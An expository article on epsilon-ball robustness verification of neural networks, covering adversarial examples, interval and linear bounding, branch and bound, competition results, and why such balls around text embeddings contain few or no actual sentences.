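# Epsilon-ball robustness verification of neural networks and why it fails for language inputs

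## Background: classifiers, adversarial examples and text as vectors

Epsilon-ball robustness verification is a method of proving that a neural network gives the same answer for every input within a small distance ε (epsilon) of a chosen input. It was developed around image classifiers, whose inputs are grids of pixel values and for which a small distance means a change too slight to notice. Researchers have since applied it to text, where the network receives numbers computed from words and the meaning of a small distance between two inputs is less clear.

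### A classifier as a function

A neural network is a function that takes a list of n real numbers (a vector) and returns a list of m real numbers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes it as built from simple nodes. A typical node multiplies its inputs by constants, adds the products and another constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A network with a single input and a single such node might compute f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). A network with millions of nodes is still a fixed formula. In a classifier, the m outputs are scores, one for each class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score.

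A 2018 California law forbids bots to mislead people about their artificial identity in order to make a sale or sway a vote. A chatbot that must admit to being a machine whenever a user asks has to detect the question, which can be phrased in many ways. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2021) contains 6,800 utterances for training and testing classifiers on this task. In 2,720 of them the user is clearly asking ("Am I talking to a real person or just a chatbot?"), in 3,400 the user is not, and 680 are ambiguous. Many of the negative examples deliberately resemble positive ones, such as "do you like robots?" or "are you a doctor?", so that a classifier cannot succeed by spotting the word "robot" or the opening "are you a". The best learned classifier that Gros and colleagues tried was BERT, a pre-trained language model with over 100 million parameters. It correctly classified 95.5%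 of the test utterances and 89.5% of a further set that crowd workers wrote afterwards.

Verification researchers then began using the dataset. In *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) merged the ambiguous utterances with the positive ones, reasoning that it is better for a bot to disclose that it is a bot too often than too seldom. Their tiny classifier takes 384 numbers representing the sentence and passes them through layers of 256, 128 and 2 nodes. The last two nodes hold the scores for "asking" and "not asking", and the network classifies about 95 to 96% of test sentences correctly. A benchmark drawn from this dataset is still in use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists it among those on which the leading verification programs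 competed.

### Adversarial examples

A test accuracy of 95% is an average over the sentences or pictures in the test set. It does not measure how a network behaves on other inputs very close to those, where neural networks turned out to perform surprisingly badly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and used optimisation to find the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They altered pictures of various things so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference, and AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labelled every one of them "ostrich". They named such inputs adversarial examples.

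Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a single step that takes little computation is often enough to change a network's answer. They computed whether raising or lowering each input value of an image would increase the network's error, then moved every value by 0.007 in the direction that would. This changed the answer of GoogLeNet, another image classifier, even though 0.007 corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record.

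Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples as the result of many small changes adding up. Suppose a node computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size m. If each input with a positive weight increases by ε and each input with a negative weight decreases by ε, every change raises the sum, for a total rise of ε·m·n. With ε = 0.007, m = 0.01 and n = 100,000, the sum rises by 7, although no input has moved by more than 0.007. They consider this the main cause of adversarial examples in deep networks too, since those networks are built largely from weighted sums.

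A reader can see every altered letter in a text, so an attacker cannot rely on invisible changes. As Casadio and colleagues point out, the attacker has to preserve the meaning instead. People can disagree about whether a rewording does this, but some cases are clear. Among the utterances that BERT mislabelled with high confidence, Gros and colleagues list "r u an machine", which any English speaker would read as a sloppily spelled "are you a machine?". This is an ordinary test error, because nobody searched for it, but an attacker would look for inputs like it.

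More testing with random noise does not show that a network is robust, because it can miss smaller changes crafted to cause errors. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on a network that reads handwritten digits. Crafted changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel (on a scale where black to white is 1) made the network misread every image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of images.

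Nobody can test every possibility either. A digit image in that dataset has 784 pixels. If each pixel can go up one grey level, go down one or stay the same, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ variants, roughly a 1 followed by 374 zeros. Deliberate search works far better than random sampling, but finding no failures still doesn't prove that none exist. SoundnessBench, one of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, contains planted failures that standard search methods have trouble finding.

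### Proof about a region

Formal verification proves that a statement holds for every input in a set, instead of testing a sample of them. For example, consider the one-node network f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) and the statement that its output is at most 2.5 for every x between 0 and 1. Tests at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.7 give 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.4, which are all below 2.5. However, f never decreases as x grows, so its largest value on the interval is f(1) = 3, and the statement is false. The same argument proves that the output is at most 3 for all of the infinitely many inputs in the interval. Verifiers for larger networks need more complex methods, and much of that complexity comes from computing upper bounds on each node's output.

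The exact statement to prove is the specification. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives its general form:

x ∈ D_in ⟹ f(x) ∈ D_out

A network satisfies the property if every input in the region D_in produces an output that meets the condition D_out. A counterexample is an input in D_in whose output violates D_out.

No one can formally specify that a network recognises a question however the user words it. The task has no mathematical definition, which is why people train a network to do it. Albarghouthi makes the same point about recognising cats and translating into Hindi, and concludes that verification must target narrower properties. For the chatbot, one such property might be that every vector in a certain region receives the label "asking". A proof of that property can be correct even if the region was a poor choice, and Albarghouthi and others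 hold that choosing what to prove is harder than proving it.

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the two standard terms for judging a verifier. A verifier is sound if the specification holds whenever the verifier returns "true", and complete if the verifier returns "true" whenever the specification holds. In practice, a complete verifier decides every case, given enough time.

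Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and, as Szász and colleagues note, one that runs an attack and answers "true" whenever the attack fails is complete, though its "true" guarantees nothing. Useful verifiers put soundness first and are then as complete as the available computing time allows. The fast ones use limits that are safe but loose, so they can return "don't know" even when a property is true, as *FAME* (2026) describes. For the most popular kinds of network, complete verification is an NP-complete problem, so the running time of every known method can increase extremely quickly as the network grows.

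Soundness is also limited because the proofs treat the network as a mathematical function computed with exact numbers, while real hardware rounds. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 in single precision but 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on such differences, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

Neural networks and program verification both go back to Alan Turing, who described trainable networks of simple units in 1948 and published a proof that a small program was correct in 1949. The two fields developed separately for decades. The discovery of adversarial examples gave verification researchers a reason to study neural networks, and in 2017 Katz and colleagues verified properties of a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. An annual competition has compared verifiers since 2020. In 2026 it ranked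 thirteen tools, awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one.

### Measuring distance

A norm defines what "close to a given input" means. It assigns a length to every vector, and the distance between two points is the length of their difference. Verification work mostly uses two norms. The Euclidean norm is the ordinary straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The maximum norm is the largest absolute value among the coordinates. The points (1, 2) and (2, 4) differ by 1 in the first coordinate and by 2 in the second, so their Euclidean distance is √(1 + 4) = √5, about 2.24, and their maximum-norm distance is 2.

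An epsilon-ball is the set of all points within distance ε of a centre. In two dimensions, the Euclidean ball is a disc, while the maximum norm gives a square with sides of length 2ε, because each coordinate can change by up to ε independently. With ε = 1 and the centre at the origin, the point (0.8, 0.8) is inside the square but outside the disc, because its Euclidean distance from the origin is about 1.13. In more dimensions the square becomes a cube, and the distance from its centre to a corner grows as ε times the square root of the number of dimensions. With the chatbot classifier's 384 numbers, a corner is almost twenty times as far from the centre as the middle of a face.

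The choice of norm decides which changes count as small. Turning one pixel from black to white moves an image by 1 in either norm. But a maximum-norm ball of radius 1 also allows every other pixel to change by that much, so it contains both the all-white and the all-black image. Verifiers still often use the maximum norm because its ball is a cube, which can be written as a list of intervals, one per coordinate, and intervals are easy to compute with.

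### From text to vectors

An image is already a vector, but a sentence has to be converted into one in stages. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single characters. *A technical curriculum on language-oriented artificial intelligence in translation and specialised communication* (2026) presents subword pieces as the compromise that current language models use, and names Byte-Pair Encoding, WordPiece and Unigram as common algorithms for choosing them. The developers decide in advance on a finite set of tokens, called the model's vocabulary. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives vocabulary sizes of 32,768 tokens for the language model Mistral Large 2 and 200,019 for gpt-oss.

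Each token has a numeric ID that identifies a row in a large table called the embedding table. The row is the token's vector, and its values come from training. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) reports that the table for Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, has about 128,000 rows of 8,192 numbers each. After this lookup, the network computes only with the vectors.

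Sentences are easier to classify when each one is represented by a single vector, whatever its length. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) runs the token vectors through BERT, which adjusts each one according to the tokens around it, and then averages them. Averaging alone works poorly, so Reimers and Gurevych trained the model further to place sentences with similar meanings close together. They used about a million pairs of sentences, labelled by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Across seven tests, the correlation between the model's similarity scores and human ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.75, which is strong but still leaves many exceptions.

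The 384 numbers in the chatbot case are a sentence embedding of this kind. The language model that produces them has hundreds of millions of parameters, which made it too large to verify, so Casadio and colleagues verified only the small classifier that takes the embedding as input. The competition benchmark uses vectors of only 30 numbers.

An embedding is a function that maps each text to a vector, but nearly all vectors correspond to no text. For example, the point halfway between the rows for two tokens in Llama 3's embedding table is a valid list of 8,192 numbers, and the network can process it, but barring a coincidence no token has that vector. At 16 bits per coordinate, there are 2¹³¹⁰⁷² different lists of that length, and the table uses about 2¹⁷ of them. Sentence embeddings also leave most vectors unused, because there are only finitely many texts up to any given length, while the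 vector space is continuous. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) state formally in *NLP Verification* that the inverse of the embedding function is undefined for some vectors.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformer language models, the family that includes BERT and Llama, turn different texts into different sequences of internal vectors. It also gives an algorithm that recovers the exact text from those vectors. This does not contradict the previous point, because the theorem covers only vectors that some text has produced. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains, each matrix of internal vectors that comes from a text comes from exactly one text. The theorem also applies to the full sequence of vectors, one per token, and does not carry over to the single averaged vector that a sentence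 classifier receives.

This difficulty hardly arises with images, because any small change to the pixel values still produces an image, though perhaps a grainy one. A small change to the 384 numbers of a sentence embedding produces a vector that the classifier will score, whether or not anybody could type a sentence that produces it. A specification for the chatbot classifier is a statement about a region of such vectors, and the verifier has to cover every vector in that region.

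## The epsilon-ball specification and how it is proved

Verification researchers most often study the specification that a classifier must give the same label to every input in an epsilon-ball around one known input. According to Albarghouthi, part of its appeal is that it is generic. Anyone with a classifier, a labelled input and a number ε can write it down, whereas writing the properties for the aircraft network took a specialist in collision avoidance.

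### The formal statement

Let f be a classifier, f_i(x) the score it gives to class i, x₀ an input and y the correct class of x₀. The specification reads:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε: f_y(x) > f_i(x) for every class i ≠ y

A single number can replace all these comparisons. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the best score among the others:

margin(x) = f_y(x) − max over i ≠ y of f_i(x)

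The margin is positive exactly when the network predicts y, so the specification holds if and only if the smallest margin in the ball is positive. Most proof methods compute a lower bound on the smallest margin, then check whether that bound is positive.

Robustness in this sense is separate from accuracy. A network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust around every picture of a cat, though it mislabels all other pictures. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves the specification. Ladner and colleagues give both figures for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One network labels 83.5% of the test photographs correctly, and a verifier could certify 66.0% at a radius of 2/255. For a network trained for the larger radius of 8/255,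 the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

The specification is also local, because it concerns only the surroundings of x₀. A global version would require any two inputs within ε of each other to receive the same label. No useful image classifier can satisfy that, because one can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog in steps smaller than ε, and the label has to change at one of them. Nobody would want a guarantee for every possible input anyway, since most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise, as Albarghouthi notes. But because the specification is local, a proof about one photograph implies nothing about another.

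### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden nodes and the following margin:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

margin = h₁ + h₂ − 1

At the input (1, 0) both hidden nodes equal 1, so the margin is 1. In the maximum-norm ball of radius ε around this input, x₁ runs from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and x₂ from −ε to ε.

As long as ε is at most 0.5, x₁ is at least as large as x₂ in absolute value, so neither ReLU receives a negative number and both can be dropped. The margin becomes (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 1. It is smallest when x₁ = 1 − ε, where it equals 2(1 − ε) − 1 = 1 − 2ε, which is positive for every ε below 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the ball contains the point (0.5, 0), whose margin is 0, so the specification fails.

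That argument relied on noticing a cancellation. A verifier needs a recipe that works on any network, including one with millions of nodes.

### Interval bound propagation

The method that needs the least computation finds a lower and an upper bound for every node, layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the lower bound uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. The upper bound does the reverse. Because ReLU never decreases, it turns the interval [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

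With ε = 0.3, the example goes like this:

1. The inputs are x₁ in [0.7, 1.3] and x₂ in [−0.3, 0.3].
2. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ lie in [0.4, 1.6].
3. ReLU leaves these intervals unchanged, since they contain no negative numbers.
4. The margin lies in [0.4 + 0.4 − 1, 1.6 + 1.6 − 1] = [−0.2, 2.2].

The lower bound is negative, so the method cannot prove robustness, even though the true range of the margin is [0.4, 1.6]. For any ε up to 0.5, the method gives a lower bound of 2(1 − 2ε) − 1 = 1 − 4ε. This is positive only for ε below 0.25, so the certified radius is half the true radius.

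Interval bounds lose precision because they treat h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary independently. The lowest value of h₁ requires x₂ = ε and the lowest value of h₂ requires x₂ = −ε, so no input gives both. Each node's interval is exact, but together the intervals allow combinations of values that never occur. Albarghouthi gives the extreme example of a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1, interval bounds allow anything from −1 to 1. In a deep network, each layer's bounds are computed from the loose bounds of the layer before, so they can quickly get looser.

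Developers can also train a network so that this crude method succeeds on it. Training with interval bounds adjusts the weights to reduce an upper bound on the error over the whole ball around each example, rather than the error on the example alone, as in ordinary training. The bounds consist of sums, products and maxima, so the usual training algorithm can work with them. Albarghouthi cites a theorem that for any robust network, there is a nearly identical one that interval bounds can prove robust, though constructing it probably takes exponential time. The CIFAR-10 networks above were trained with a later version of this training method.

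### Zonotopes and linear relaxation

Better methods track some of the dependencies between nodes. A zonotope writes every value as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. With ε = 0.3, the inputs are x₁ = 1 + 0.3a and x₂ = 0.3b. The hidden nodes are then 1 + 0.3a − 0.3b and 1 + 0.3a + 0.3b. Adding them cancels the b terms, and the margin is 1 + 0.6a, whose exact range is [0.4, 1.6]. In this example, zonotopes certify every ε below 0.5.

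The difficulty returns when a ReLU's input z can be negative or positive, because the function then bends inside the input interval [l, u], where l < 0 < u. The tightest convex shape containing this bent graph is a triangle, bounded below by the lines 0 and z and above by the line u(z − l)/(u − l). Zonotopes cannot represent a triangle because their opposite sides are parallel, so they use a parallelogram whose lower and upper edges both have slope u/(u − l).

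Keeping whole triangles requires solving linear programs, which becomes slow on large networks. DeepPoly and CROWN, two closely related methods, keep just one lower line and one upper line for each node. They start from the margin and work backwards. Each node that enters with a positive weight gives way to its lower line, and each node with a negative weight to its upper line, until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function c·x + d that never exceeds the margin. Its minimum over the ball has a simple formula:

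c·x₀ + d − ε(|c₁| + … + |c_n|)

This is for the maximum norm. For the Euclidean norm, the Euclidean length of c replaces the sum in brackets. Interval bounds can't represent a Euclidean ball directly, so it must first be enclosed in a cube.

Moving the example's input to (1, 0.5) and setting ε = 0.45 shows what the choice of line does. Now x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.4, 1.4] and x₁ + x₂ in [0.6, 2.4], so only the first ReLU has a bend to deal with. Any line s·(x₁ − x₂) with a slope s between 0 and 1 stays below it. Substituting that line gives

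margin ≥ (1 + s)x₁ + (1 − s)x₂ − 1

where x₁ is at least 0.55 and x₂ at least 0.05. The parallelogram's slope is 1.4/1.8 = 7/9, which gives a lower bound of about −0.011, and the proof narrowly fails. A slope of 0 gives −0.4, the same as interval bounds. A slope of 1 gives 0.1, and the proof succeeds.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN and attributed its larger certified radii to choosing the lines separately for each neuron. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, is the special case in which the two lines are parallel. The later α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice can make the method miss a proof but cannot make it produce a false one.

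### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, the verifier can split the problem and bound each piece separately. The bounds are tighter on smaller pieces, and if all of them are positive, the specification holds on the whole ball.

For the input (1, 0) with ε = 0.3, interval bounds gave −0.2, but splitting the ball at x₂ = 0 gives a proof. In the half where x₂ is between 0 and 0.3, x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.4 and x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.7, so the margin is at least 0.1. The other half has the same bound by symmetry. Radii closer to the true limit need more pieces. With k equal slices along x₂, the interval lower bound is 1 − 2ε − 2ε/k, so the proof takes 10 slices at ε = 0.45 and 50 at ε = 0.49.

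Slicing the input region works when the input has a few dimensions but is impractical when it has thousands of pixels. On larger networks, verifiers instead split on a ReLU, treating positive and negative inputs to it as separate cases. At (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.45, the parallelogram's bound failed by 0.011, but splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂, the input to h₁, proves that the margin is positive. If x₁ − x₂ is positive, the margin is 2x₁ − 1, which is at least 0.1 because x₁ is at least 0.55. If it is negative, then h₁ = 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is also at least 0.1 because x₂ is larger than x₁.

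The second case works only if the calculation uses the fact that x₂ exceeds x₁. Without it, the bound would be 0.05 + 0.55 − 1 = −0.4. β-CROWN adds such conditions to the backward calculation. Together with α-CROWN it forms α,β-CROWN, the program that won the 2026 competition.

Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear on each piece, and a linear program finds the exact minimum. The procedure is therefore complete, but with n undecided ReLUs it may have to examine 2ⁿ pieces.

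### Solving for a counterexample

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. To verify a specification, one encodes the network, the ball and the negation of the desired conclusion as constraints. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the specification is true.

For the input (1, 0) with ε = 0.3, the constraints are 0.7 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1.3, −0.3 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.3, the two equations for h₁ and h₂, and h₁ + h₂ − 1 ≤ 0. The bounds on x₁ and x₂ make both ReLU inputs at least 0.4, so the last constraint becomes 2x₁ ≤ 1. That contradicts x₁ ≥ 0.7, so the solver reports that no counterexample exists.

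All of these constraints are linear except the ReLUs. A naive solver tries both cases of each ReLU, up to 2ⁿ combinations for n ReLUs, which limited early tools to networks with perhaps 10 to 20 hidden nodes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs directly. It represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output. It starts from values that may violate some bounds or some ReLUs and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only occasionally, and many ReLUs need neither repair nor splitting. Katz and colleagues used it on 45 aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs each and proved, for instance, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

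Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. NeuralSAT, a newer program of the same kind, combines techniques from logic solvers with bounds on the neurons' values. It came fourth in the 2026 competition.

### Why some cases stay undecided

Deciding whether the region contains an input whose output meets a given condition, such as a wrong label, is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues published a proof of this, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in it and repaired them. One gap was in the claim that a counterexample can be checked quickly. This requires a counterexample with a short description, which the original proof had not shown to exist.

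Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem remains NP-hard even when the network has one hidden layer and one output, and each condition bounds a single number. The hard part is choosing the right case for each ReLU. Once those cases are chosen, a linear program solves the rest in polynomial time. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and practical cases can be much easier. Four tools solved all 100 networks in one competition benchmark. These networks encode logic puzzles of the kind used in the hardness proofs, with up to 100 variables.

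An answer of "unknown", whether due to loose bounds or lack of time, doesn't show whether the specification is true or false. On the example at (1, 0), interval bounds fail at ε = 0.3, where the specification is true, and also at ε = 0.6, where it is false because the point (0.4, 0) has a margin of −0.2. Telling these cases apart requires a tighter bound or a search for counterexamples, and good verifiers use both. Even so, when Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 image specifications, 2,994 (about 5%) remained undecided, and the share for one network was 14%.

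### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The annual competition had 30 benchmarks in 2026, up from the 25 reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the 2026 main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108.

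The following table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on five of the benchmarks, from the figures of Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Network | Input region | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 parameters | ranges of five flight measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 parameters | ball of radius 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
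| Certified training | convolutional image classifiers | balls of radius 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | balls of radius 1 to 15 grey levels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The aircraft properties took between seconds and days in the original work, and some runs never finished. The competition allows about two minutes each.

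A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has nearly two thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its cases. Part of the reason is probably that changing only one or a few pixels leaves many ReLUs fixed as active or inactive. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, although the benchmark's designers made these transformers shallow and replaced an awkward component.

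The percentages do not measure what share of ordinary photographs a verifier can certify, because the benchmark's designers choose the cases. For the vision transformers, they discarded images that a simple method could verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample. Removing the images with known counterexamples also means that false proofs can go unnoticed. The tool ACT answered "true" on all 200 transformer cases, including the 77 that the winner left unresolved, and Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

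Two other image benchmarks show how much branch and bound contributes. Their designers had removed every image that plain CROWN can certify. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses an attack followed by CROWN and α-CROWN, proved none of the 400 remaining cases. α,β-CROWN proved 266. (SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.)

### Why the ball suits images, and where it stops

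A radius of 1/255 lets each colour value of a pixel move up or down by one level on its 256-level scale. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 such values. If none is at the end of the scale, each can take three levels, so the ball contains 3³⁰⁷² different photographs that an ordinary image file can store. They all look like the original to a person, so they should all receive the same label. A certificate covers all of these photographs. It also covers the points between the levels, which such a file cannot store exactly, but these are only slightly different shades of the same picture.

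The assumption that every image in the ball has the same correct label fails as the ball grows. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a maximum-norm ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the uniformly grey image whose pixels are all 0.5. The balls around a cat image and a dog image both contain it, and no network can label it both "cat" and "dog". More generally, if two images with different labels are a distance d apart, the specification cannot hold for both at a radius of d/2 or more. The usual radii, such as 8/255 (about 0.03), are far below these limits.

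But a small ball leaves out many changes that people consider harmless. If a white digit on a black background moves sideways by one pixel, pixels along its edges can switch completely between black and white, which is a maximum-norm distance of 1. A slight rotation does much the same. Brightening the whole picture by 0.1 moves it well outside a ball of radius 8/255, though any viewer would still recognise it. A ball large enough to include these pictures would also include the grey image and a great deal of noise.

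In 2021 Albarghouthi considered it unclear whether verification would work for changes such as rotation. Researchers have since made some progress by choosing a different region. One competition benchmark puts a second network in front of a digit classifier. This network takes a digit and a few numbers that control the digit's slant, and produces the slanted picture. The verifier then covers a ball of these numbers instead of a ball of pixels. Six tools settled all 72 cases, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples, but the proofs cover only the slanted digits that the second network can produce. Another benchmark covers small camera movements in a room, using the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 cases, for movements on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

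## What an epsilon-ball around a text contains

An image classifier receives the picture as a vector, so an epsilon-ball has one obvious centre. A text classifier turns a sentence into several sets of vectors before producing a label, and a ball can surround any of them. Two certificates with the same ε can therefore cover very different inputs.

### Where to draw the ball

A classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative might be given the review "the movie was good". The embedding maps each of the four words to a vector of d numbers, and the network receives these four vectors.

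The smallest region comes from varying one word vector, such as the one for "good", by up to ε and keeping the other three fixed. Every text in this region begins with "the movie was" and ends with a word whose vector lies within ε of the vector for "good".

A verifier can also vary all four vectors, each by up to ε. The region might then contain "this film was great". If kᵢ words of the vocabulary lie within ε of word i, counting the word itself, the region contains k₁ × k₂ × k₃ × k₄ texts. If each word has two neighbours within ε, that is 81 texts. But if no word has a neighbour within ε, the region contains only the original text, and varying more words makes the proof harder without adding any texts.

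A variant joins the four vectors into one list of 4d numbers and draws a single ball around it. With the maximum norm, this gives the same region as four separate balls, because each coordinate can still move by up to ε independently. With the Euclidean norm, the squared distances moved by the four vectors must sum to at most ε², so if one vector moves by the full ε, the others cannot move at all.

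Each of these balls contains only texts with the same number of words as the original. "The movie was really good" has five word vectors, so it lies outside the ball at every radius. So does "an enjoyable thriller", which *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2022) uses as an example of a favourable review that word-for-word replacement cannot reach.

A ball around a question's sentence vector could also contain the vector of a longer or shorter rewording, because the chatbot classifier receives 384 numbers however long the question is. But the proof covers only this small classifier, which has about 10,000 parameters in the experiments of Casadio and colleagues. It does not cover the language model that determines which sentences receive nearby vectors.

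The ball can also surround a hidden state, meaning the vectors a network computes at a layer between input and output. The proof then covers only the later layers, so there are fewer operations to bound. But checking whether a text is in the ball requires running it through the earlier layers. A sentence vector is also a hidden state if the language model and classifier are treated as one network.

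### Continuous and discrete robustness

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska give separate definitions for robustness over vectors and robustness over texts. Let V be a finite vocabulary, E the embedding that gives each word its vector, and x the list of vectors for a text of l words. Ball_ε(x) is the usual epsilon-ball around x. A network f has local continuous robustness at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in Ball_ε(x)

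The discrete ball keeps only those points of the epsilon-ball in which every vector belongs to a word:

D-Ball_ε(x) = E(V)ˡ ∩ Ball_ε(x)

Here E(V)ˡ is the set of all sequences of l word vectors. The network has local discrete robustness at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in D-Ball_ε(x)

Even the discrete ball can contain word sequences that are not proper sentences. The ball around "The movie was good" includes "The movie movie good" if the vectors for "was" and "movie" are close enough. The number of sequences in the ball is therefore an upper limit on the number of meaningful sentences within ε.

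Continuous robustness implies discrete robustness. The epsilon-ball contains every point of the discrete ball, so if f has the same output throughout the epsilon-ball, it has the same output throughout the discrete ball. The reverse does not hold, because f can have the same output throughout the discrete ball and a different output at points of the epsilon-ball that correspond to no word.

### A vocabulary of three words

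Let the words have these vectors:

- good: (1.0, 0.2)
- great: (1.2, 0.5)
- bad: (0.9, −0.05)

Suppose the classifier computes x₂ − 0.1 and labels a word "positive" when the result is above zero. The result is 0.1 for "good", 0.4 for "great" and −0.15 for "bad", so all three labels are correct.

Under the maximum norm, "great" differs from "good" by 0.2 in the first coordinate and 0.3 in the second, so the distance is 0.3. For "bad" the differences are 0.1 and 0.25, so the distance is 0.25. As the ball around "good" grows, the following happens:

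1. Below ε = 0.1, the smallest result in the ball is 0.1 − ε, which is above zero. The network is robust in both senses, and the ball contains no word except "good".
2. From 0.1 up to 0.25, "good" is still the only word in the ball, so discrete robustness holds trivially. Continuous robustness fails. At ε = 0.2, for instance, the ball contains (1.0, 0.05), where the result is −0.05, but no word has that vector.
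3. At 0.25, "bad" enters the ball and discrete robustness fails as well. It ought to fail, since a network that met the specification would have to call "bad" positive.
4. At 0.3, "great" enters.

The second step shows that the reverse implication fails. The classifier makes no mistake on any word, but a verifier would correctly report that the specification is false.

A different classifier, which answers "positive" whenever x₂ is above −0.04, also labels the three words correctly. It does better around "good", where it is robust for every ε below 0.24. But no classifier that separates "good" from "bad" can be robust around "good" at ε = 0.25 or more, so no certificate for such a classifier can reach "great". Every certificate around "good" in this vocabulary is therefore vacuous, because the proof, though correct, covers infinitely many vectors but no word other than "good" itself.

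This happens even though both classifiers give the right label at every point on the straight line from "good" to "great". A ball grows equally in all directions, so the nearest misclassified point in any direction limits its size. The ball can also contain points with no clear correct label. At ε = 0.2, the ball around "good" contains (0.9, 0), which is four times as close to "bad" as to "good", yet the specification requires the classifier to label it "positive".

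The three vectors are invented, but it is realistic for "bad" to lie close to "good". Many embeddings give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, and people write "the movie was bad" in much the same places as "the movie was good". La Malfa and Kwiatkowska note that it is not unusual for the vectors of these two words to be close together. We would have to measure real sentences to know whether they follow the same order as these three words.

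### Why texts take up no volume

The three words are points in a square, and together they have zero area. Each point fits inside a small square with sides of length δ, and the total area of these three small squares, 3δ², can be made as small as we like.

The same argument works for any finite vocabulary in any number of dimensions. With N words and d dimensions, the small cubes have total volume at most Nδᵈ, which again shrinks to zero as δ does. For texts of l words, N becomes the vocabulary size raised to the power l, which is enormous but still finite.

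Sentence vectors can come from texts of any length, so there are infinitely many possible texts, but they can be listed one after another. If the first text's vector is enclosed in a cube of volume δ, the second in a cube of volume δ/2, the third in one of δ/4 and so on, the total volume is 2δ. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the vectors together occupy zero volume, and a vector picked uniformly at random from a ball has zero probability of being the embedding of any text. Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between regions of vectors and sets of sentences the embedding gap.

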